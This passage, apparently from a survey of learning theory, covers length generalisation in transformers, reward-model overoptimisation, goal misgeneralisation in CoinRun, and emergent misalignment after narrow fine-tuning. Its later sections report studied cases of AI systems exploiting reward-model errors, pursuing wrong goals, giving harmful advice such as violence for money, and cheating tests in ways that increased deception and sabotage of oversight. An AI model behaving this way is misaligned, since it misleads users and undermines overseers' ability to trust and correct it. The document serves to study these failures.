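The regret per input shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, for every possible sequence. But regret only compares the learner with the best of its predictors. If that predictor is wrong on 40% of 10,000 inputs, a learner with 1,000 predictors may make almost 4,200 mistakes and still meet the guarantee. If the adversary decides every label by tossing a coin, every learner will be wrong about half the time.

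A learner with low regret can also make many mistakes in a short stretch. Suppose the two predictors are the shortcut and the sound feature, and the change comes after 5,000 of 10,000 inputs. The sound feature will make about 1,000 mistakes in total, so the learner will make at most about 1,059 on average. But when the change comes, the shortcut has made about 250 fewer mistakes than the sound feature and has nearly all the weight. The sound feature needs about 310 more inputs to catch up, and the learner gets about 250 of them wrong. The learner's total stays low because it had avoided about as many mistakes earlier by following the shortcut.

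The learner recovers only because it receives the correct answer after every prediction. A hospital may have to wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and the learner can't update its weights until then.

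## Guarantees for inputs of unlimited length

Some tasks, such as adding two numbers or checking that the brackets in a formula match, have one correct rule for inputs of every length. The training examples always have a maximum length, and a low risk gives little assurance about longer inputs. Theorists therefore ask when training on strings up to some length can produce a rule that is correct on every string.

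Suppose one rule for labelling strings of the letters a and b accepts every string, and another accepts only those with at most ten a's. The two rules agree on all 2,047 strings of up to ten letters (counting the empty one) and first differ on a string of eleven a's. They disagree on practically all random strings of 100 letters. Training on longer strings only raises the length at which such rules can first differ. If a learner sees every string of up to 1,000 letters and all of them are acceptable, "at most 1,000 a's" fits the labels as well as "accept everything".

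### Being right eventually

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could at least be right from some point on. His learner receives an endless sequence of labelled strings and guesses a rule after each one. It identifies the true rule in the limit if, after finitely many strings, it settles on a correct rule and never changes it.

A learner can find a rule that is correct for inputs of every length by going through a fixed list of candidates that includes the true rule and choosing the first one that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many candidates come before the true rule, and each wrong one mislabels some string. Once the data include such a string for each of them, the learner's choice is correct and never changes. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) applies this argument to a learner that sees every labelled string up to a growing length. The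 method works for any list that a computer can generate, as long as the computer can also apply each rule to any string. If the list runs from simple rules to complicated ones, the learner always chooses the simplest rule that fits, a bias that neural networks partly share.

Suppose the list starts with "accept everything" and continues with "no a's", "at most one a", "at most two a's" and so on. If the true limit is ten a's, the learner outputs "accept everything" until it sees a string of eleven a's labelled "reject". It then switches permanently to the true rule. If the true rule is "accept everything", the learner is right from the start but can never confirm it, because some limit on the number of a's fits any finite amount of data. A developer who has trained on strings of up to 1,000 letters can't tell whether the learner has found the true rule or will have to switch at 1,001.

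Chen and colleagues also consider a learner that may decline to answer until it is certain, but must be correct when it answers. No such learner exists, even for the class of all finite sets of strings.

### A finite total of errors

Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor in 1964 with a much more definite guarantee. It predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and sees each bit after predicting it. It gives every possible program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and combines the predictions of the programs whose output has matched the sequence so far. If a program of $k$ bits prints the whole sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits satisfy

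$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_n) \le k \ln 2 + \text{constant}$$

where $p_n$ is the probability it gave to the correct $n$th bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound in this form. It has a short derivation:

1. The program that prints the sequence has a weight of about $2^{-k}$ and never makes an error, so the predictor gives the first $n$ bits together a probability of at least about $2^{-k}$, however large $n$ is.
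2. This probability is the product of $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of $\ln(1/p_i)$ is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant.
3. For any probability $p$, $1 - p$ is at most $\ln(1/p)$.

For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total error is at most 69 plus a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the sequence. The errors become so rare that their total stays finite, unlike those of a predictor with a fixed positive risk.

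The bound also applies to strings of unlimited length. If we list all strings from shortest to longest, their labels form a sequence. A short labelling rule gives this sequence a short program, so Solomonoff's predictor has a small total error over strings of every length, and almost none beyond some length. Nobody can say in advance what that length is, and the predictor needs the correct label after every prediction.

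The larger drawback is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, a short program can calculate each prediction and print the bit with the lower predicted probability. The predictor then gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 1/2 at every step, so its total error is infinite on a sequence with a short program. Solomonoff's probabilities avoid this only because they are uncomputable. A computer can approximate the weights behind them ever more closely from below, but there is no general way to calculate how close the approximation is.

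The bound also becomes less useful when only some of the bits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a sequence that alternates between inputs and labels, such as film files, each followed by a label for whether the film is in colour. The labelling rule may be simple, but $k$ also has to cover the films. They prove that no fixed number bounds the total error on the labels alone, even when every label is 0. The growth they prove is very slow, roughly logarithmic in the number of labels. The sum of the squared errors stays finite if a program with a known time limit computes the labels. A variant that predicts only the labels, and not the inputs, has a finite total error.

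### Producing valid strings

Gold's learner, as described so far, sees examples of both labels, but a collection of text mostly contains sentences people write and doesn't mark the impossible ones. Gold proved that identification in the limit fails even for quite simple families of rules when a learner sees only acceptable strings.

The rules about a's are such a family. An adversary shows strings without a's until the learner names "no a's", which it must do at some point because that may be the true rule. The adversary then adds strings with one a until the learner names "at most one a", and so on. If the adversary eventually shows every string, the true rule is "accept everything", and the learner has named a wrong rule infinitely many times. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains a different problem with naming the first rule that fits. If the learner reaches a rule that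 accepts too much before it reaches the true one, no acceptable string will ever contradict the broader rule.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the learner an easier task, which is to output a new acceptable string after each example without having to name the rule. They prove that one algorithm succeeds from some point on for every list of candidate languages, where a language is any infinite set of strings. The algorithm gets no feedback on its outputs and can only check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

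In the family about a's, the learner can succeed by outputting strings made only of b's, which are acceptable under every rule and never run out. The general algorithm, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises, keeps a chain of candidate languages, each of which contains every example so far and is a subset of the one before. After $n$ examples, it outputs a new string from the last language in the chain that is among the first $n$ candidates on the list. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently. Every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so all further outputs are acceptable.

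This safety can reduce variety. A learner that writes only b's makes no errors but never produces most of the acceptable strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early outputs, which may come from too large a language, to hallucination. They compare its later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

If the list of candidates is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for generation but not for identification. Suppose the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length". However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next may have odd length, but the learner can safely output even-length strings from the beginning.

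### How long the training strings must be

A developer needs to know when to stop collecting longer strings. Chen and colleagues show that this can be possible if the developer knows a limit $c$ on the complexity of the true rule. Let $F_c$ be the set of rules with a description of complexity at most $c$. Its length complexity is

$$N(c) = \min\{n : \text{any two different rules in } F_c \text{ disagree on a string of length at most } n\}$$

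With all labelled strings up to this length, the true rule is the only one in $F_c$ that fits, so a learner that returns the simplest fitting rule will be right at every length. With only shorter strings, some pair of rules in $F_c$ fits the same data. A learner that returns one of them would be wrong if the other were true, so no learner can guarantee success for the whole class.

If the candidate rules are "accept everything" and "accept strings with at most $n$ a's" for every $n$ from 0 to $K$, the length complexity is $K + 1$. A limit written in 20 binary digits can be as high as 1,048,575, so learning a rule with a short description may require training strings of over a million letters.

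Finite automata need much shorter strings. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, some of which mean "accept" if the string ends there. For automata with at most $c$ states, Chen and colleagues give a sufficient length of $2c - 2$. The standard argument starts with the states of two automata, at most $2c$ in total, and sorts them into an accepting group and a rejecting group. Each round then splits every group whose members move to different groups on the same letter. After $r$ rounds, two states are in different groups exactly if some string of at most $r$ letters is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Each round adds at least one group until the splitting stops for good. Since there are two groups at the start and at most $2c$ at the end, the process takes at most $2c - 2$ rounds.

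Parity, the rule that accepts strings with an even number of a's, needs two states. A learner that knows the rule needs at most two states can identify it from the seven strings of up to two letters. The rule "at most ten a's" needs 12 states, so a learner that knows this limit can identify it from the strings of up to 22 letters, of which there are 8.4 million.

Chen and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. The length complexity is finite for each $c$, but no program can take $c$ as input and always return a number at least that large.

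The proof connects length complexity to the problem of deciding whether two descriptions define the same language. If a program could calculate a sufficient length, it could decide this for any two grammars by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but it is known that no program can decide this for all grammars. Conversely, if a program can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent, it can go through all pairs with complexity at most $c$, discard the equivalent ones, and search each remaining pair for the shortest string on which they disagree. The length of the longest such string is the length complexity.

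### Programs that count

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. An average over all earlier positions can work as a count, for example of how many hold the letter a.

C-RASP is a small programming language based on this ability. A program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets match and never nest more than four deep. The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets must stay between 0 and 4 at every position and be 0 at the end. Checking every position takes a second layer of counting, because the program has to count the positions where this difference is out of range.

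Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually gets every length right on tasks that C-RASP can express. Chen and colleagues then found explicit training lengths that suffice in simple cases. For a class of one-layer programs, this length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a bound for a restricted kind of two-layer program, which can't express the limit of four in the bracket example.

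*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer C-RASP programs in general have no computable length bound. The same is true of transformers with two or more layers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, because they can express exactly the same rules as C-RASP.

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly if the equation can be solved:

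1. Break the equation into steps of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$.
2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. A string then satisfies $x + y = z$ if it has as many z's as x's and y's together, which a program can check by counting.
3. For multiplication, use repeated blocks. The string xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY stands for $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, since it has three x's, two y's and six z's. The capitals are helper letters. At every y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y they must be level, so every block has the right size.
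4. Join the strings for all the steps with separators, and check that each variable has the same count wherever it appears.

If a program could calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP, it could also decide whether a given C-RASP program accepts no inputs, and hence whether a given Diophantine equation has a solution.

The shortest accepted string can be very long. For example, the smallest solution of $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ with $y > 0$ has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$, so the string for $x^2$ alone would have more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ letters. A learner given every shorter string would have only rejected examples, and "reject everything" would be the simplest rule that fits them.

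If the transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed threshold, and Yang and colleagues prove that a length exponential in the size of the program or transformer is then enough. In the worst case no shorter length is enough, because a transformer with $p$ bits of precision can recognise the set of strings with at least $2^p$ a's, which contains no string shorter than $2^p$. This case is more realistic because real computers round, but an exponential length can still be far too long to be practical.

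Tolerating small errors can make the problem easier. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) study one- and two-layer transformers whose outputs only have to be approximately right in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. For any long string, they construct a shorter one that gives nearly the same output, for instance by keeping each letter's share of the string about the same. Two transformers that agree on all the short strings must therefore nearly agree on the long ones. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict their result, because the two-layer bound assumes that small changes inside the network have limited effects, while C-RASP programs seem to need sudden jumps.

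### A few long strings or many short ones

The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so if the required length is exponential in the size of the rule, the number of strings is doubly exponential. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show that exponentially many training strings are enough for one-layer C-RASP and for the kind of C-RASP that counts only up to a threshold. In both cases, any two different rules disagree on some string with a short description in terms of repeats, such as "a million a's, then one b", and there are only exponentially many such descriptions.

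This may explain why transformers fail on a task that C-RASP can express. They generally fail to learn parity for strings longer than those they trained on, which fits the theory because C-RASP can't express parity. But they also fail on a bounded version that accepts only strings with an even number of a's up to a maximum $k$, even when $k$ is about 50. C-RASP can express this version, but the program has to list every allowed number, so its size grows in proportion to $k$ and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially in $k$. "More than $k$ a's" takes a program of about $\log k$ symbols, so its bound is only polynomial in $k$, and transformers learned it almost perfectly in Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments. The team acknowledges that it has only an upper bound for bounded parity, which is consistent with the failures but doesn't prove that so many examples are necessary.

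A real training set is a random sample, so its size and the length of its strings both matter. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error in terms of both, for transformers that round everywhere. They compare the trained transformer with the true rule using an automaton that can stay in a state or move on but never return to an earlier one. If $C$ is an upper limit on the number of moves, a string that causes $C$ moves has certainly reached a final state, and longer strings can't reveal anything new. With an alphabet of $s$ letters, each random letter causes a move with probability at least $1/s$ until the automaton reaches a final state. For $m$ random training strings of up to $K$ letters, the share of random strings of any greater length on which the trained transformer is wrong is at most

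$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{m \cdot a(K)}$$

with high probability. Here $B$ depends on the sizes of the two transformers, and $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With two letters and $C = 20$, the bound gives the following requirements. The last two columns are relative to what would be needed if every string were certain to reach a final state.

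| Longest training string | $a(K)$ | Strings needed | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | 1,048,576 | 21 million |
| 25 | 0.002 | 490 | 12,300 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 20 | 608 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 71 |
| 80 | almost 1 | 1.0 | 80 |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 letters cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000, but doubling it again reduces it only slightly. Below 20 letters, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

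Henry and colleagues tested the trade-off with ordinary gradient-based training on three kinds of task, including detecting whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. They evaluated the models on strings five times as long as the training strings, using only training runs that had fitted every label. Longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of strings needed, as predicted. The constants in the theorem are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model. The guarantee applies to random strings, so a transformer that meets it may still be wrong on unusual strings, such as one letter repeated many times.

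### Addition, copying and parity in practice

Yang and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add numbers. After training on 15-digit numbers, none of the models could add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain amount of data, more examples made little difference. In other experiments, generalisation extended from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but performance always declined once the inputs were long enough.

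According to Izzo and colleagues, Samy Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers could copy strings longer than those in training if no symbol occurred twice, but failed when symbols repeated. Without repeats, a simple rule works at every length: find the last copied symbol in the original string and output the symbol after it. When a symbol occurs several times, this rule no longer determines which symbol to output.

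Seven short strings are enough to identify parity among two-state automata, but transformers fail on it even after training on far longer strings. A rule that is simple for an automaton can be difficult or impossible for a transformer to represent at every length, so these failures have little to do with how complicated parity is in general.

Transformers usually receive a position encoding, a signal that marks where each symbol stands in the string. This creates a practical obstacle, because long inputs may contain positions or distances that never occurred in training. Researchers have designed encodings that work better on longer inputs, and have also let networks write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) tested both ideas on networks with about a million parameters.

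Valle and Reid's inputs were strings of matched brackets, usually 32 pairs. One task was to output the opening brackets on the way to the most deeply nested pair. The other was to find the largest group of neighbouring pairs with nothing inside them. A scratchpad trace repeated the string with some brackets removed each time, until only the answer remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for depths or group sizes that they left out of training.

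| Task | Left out of training | Answer only | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest pair | middle depths | 80.5 | 98.0 |
| Deepest pair | greatest depths | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Deepest pair | smallest depths | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| Largest group | middle sizes | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Largest group | largest sizes | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Largest group | smallest sizes | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Traces nearly closed the gap when the values missing from training lay between values the networks had seen, but the networks remained unreliable outside that range. Traces made results worse at the smallest depths, where solving the problem takes more steps than any training trace contained. Replacing the content of the traces with dots brought the deepest-pair results below 10%, which shows that the content mattered.

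All the networks in the table were trained with gaps in their position numbers, so that training covered high numbers without long strings. With traces, this raised accuracy at the greatest depths from 53.5% to 66.7%, but without traces it hardly helped. Unfamiliar depths caused difficulty as well as unfamiliar lengths. A network trained only on strings with 32 pairs and a depth of 16 was right on 99.8% of new strings of that kind, 35% of strings with the same depth but other lengths, and none of the strings with the same length but other depths.

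The evidence on large language models is harder to interpret. Valle and Reid cite a 2025 paper in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that leading models of the time failed on computational tasks above a certain complexity. Researchers dispute whether the cause was the models' design or limits on context length and computing budget, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A model that can run code may also write a program to add long numbers. Testing it on addition then shows whether it can write a correct program, but gives little evidence about whether the network itself can add numbers of any length.

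### What the idealised learner leaves out

The learner in Chen and colleagues' theory receives every string up to the required length. For a two-letter alphabet and a length of 40, that is about 2.2 trillion strings. The learner also has unlimited time to search for the simplest rule, which is intractable in general even for finite automata. Every label must be correct, because a single wrong one can rule out the true rule.

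Yang and colleagues argue that if the problem is hard under such favourable conditions, it must be harder for gradient descent on limited data. This holds for a guarantee that covers a whole class of rules but, like the no-free-lunch theorems, it doesn't show that any particular task is hard. A learner that starts with the rule "accept everything" needs no data if that rule is true, and gradient descent may also favour the right rule for some tasks. In addition, a user who adds 60-digit numbers doesn't need a network that is right at every length.

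The theory also assumes that the developer knows a limit on the complexity of the true rule. The developer can work out this limit from the rule itself if the task is artificial, but has to guess it if the task is known only through examples. If the guess is too low, the learner may fit every string up to the prescribed length and still return a rule that is wrong on longer ones.

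## When the learned predictor is a goal or a reward

A predictor that has learned a wrong rule for long strings does no harm until someone gives it a long string. The problem is more serious when a program searches for the action that a predictor scores highest, because the search tends to find actions whose scores are far too high. These actions are mostly unlike the training examples, since training would have corrected large errors on familiar actions.

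Suppose a predictor scores answers to questions and is accurate except on one answer in 1,000, to which it gives an absurdly high score. About 0.2% of random pairs of answers contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. A program that picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will pick an overrated answer about 1% of the time, but this rises to 63% when it picks from 1,000 answers and over 99% when it picks from 5,000.

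### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers of chatbots use a predictor of this kind, called a reward model, to steer a language model towards answers that people like. Human judges see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns a reward $r$ into a probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

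If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model that gives the answers is called the policy, the general name for a predictor whose outputs are actions. Two common methods optimise a policy against a reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to raise its average reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both methods change the distribution of answers, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was fitted to.

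### Reward models with equal accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward models that score equally well on held-out comparisons still agree after this change. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, were right on 71.4% of held-out comparisons of summaries on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

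Two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Each model's top-ranked answers got significantly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds, which suggests that the models were not just choosing among about equally good answers. Using larger reward models did not remove this gap in scores. Models that shared a pretraining seed gave each other's top-ranked answers higher scores, so they also shared some errors. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was small.

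Eisenstein and colleagues then used the average reward from an ensemble of five reward models to choose among sampled summaries, and used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time when the ensemble used five different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when it used five fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it judged, so it may have shared their errors. A second judge without that training also favoured ensembles, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

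Ensembles of reward models did not help with errors that all the members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers contained a list, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, which leaves fewer statements that could be false.

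### How far to optimise

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

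The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the change in the gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the policy is worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000.

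Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the same selection effect that inflates the best of many validation scores. If true quality and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, this effect would slow the rise in true quality but couldn't make it fall. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow larger on unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons and found that the reinforcement-learning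 formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4 as the judge.

These formulas leave open how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

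$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a short argument. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and they carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore gain no more than it would by picking the best of those relevant answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

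The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests increasing $K$ in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger divergence gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\ln M$ and 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. But the derivation doesn't fully explain why the curve fits, because its simplified case rules out learning about one answer from another, while the experiment used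 new prompts and new answers. Both this study and Gao's measured quality by a model's score, which may differ from human judgement.

### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct in every training example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward throughout training.

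Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal. The coin may still have influenced the agent, since it missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

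Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The 100,000 levels already varied widely, but none of that variation separated the coin from the end of the level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

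Other games needed more variation. Agents trained in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents still partly relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward did not determine whether they should follow colour or shape, but they chose the gem 89% of the time.

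The agent's behaviour in CoinRun also fits more than one wrong goal, such as moving right or reaching the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports moving right as the goal. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part of the system that chooses actions.

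Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following fixed reactions to what was in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and a path that is more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. They checked this definition on artificial paths across a grid. A direct route to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

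### Finding the levels that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when a wrong goal can survive training. A level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal there can lose more than some amount $C$ of the true reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and the agent loses nothing by pursuing the wrong goal on the rest, then an agent that pursues it everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average may return that agent if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

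If only 1% of training levels distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, an agent with the wrong goal may lose as little as 0.01 on average in training. If 90% of the levels it meets in use distinguish the two goals, and it loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem proves only that this can happen. When 2% of coins were moved in CoinRun, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most about 2% of its reward, yet training mostly didn't produce such agents.

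Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has zero regret on every level, so if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, approximate versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent goal misgeneralisation.

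### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes in behaviour

A similar ambiguity can arise when developers fine-tune language models on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to get money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the harmful answers largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused them.

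Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the models broadly misaligned on 44 test questions. Correct answers did not. The effect was slightly larger for subtly wrong answers than for obviously wrong ones. It did not depend on earlier safety training, since a version of the model without that training was also affected.

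Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though a reward gives the model much less information than a written answer. Training on real programming tasks in which the model could cheat the tests had a weaker effect. It increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment.

There are three main explanations of why such narrow data change behaviour so widely. One is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that became more active after fine-tuning, and called one of them a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

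Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Retraining a model without those stories would test more directly whether they are the source.

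Another explanation is that the model infers from the examples what kind of author wrote them, and fine-tuning changes its general representation of the author it is imitating, which affects its answers on every subject. Someone who writes competent but insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, while a teacher of computer security has a good reason to write it. This explanation fits the result for the security course. It is also compatible with the persona explanation, since fine-tuning could change the representation by strengthening a malicious character.

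The third explanation is that training reaches a broad change more easily than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Such a model may still exist, but if training rarely reaches it, low loss on the narrow task will usually come with the broad change.

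### How solid the effect is

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises these explanations for relying on subjectively defined changes to a model's internal activity and on particular datasets. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.88% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on harmless data about scatological preferences. The figure was 4.01% in an earlier study that used insecure code. If harmless data can have as large an effect as malicious data, a low rate of misaligned answers is weak evidence that a model has inferred malice from its training examples.

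*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the models' misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a surface difference from the data while keeping its meaning, the models could repeatedly become misaligned again and recover.

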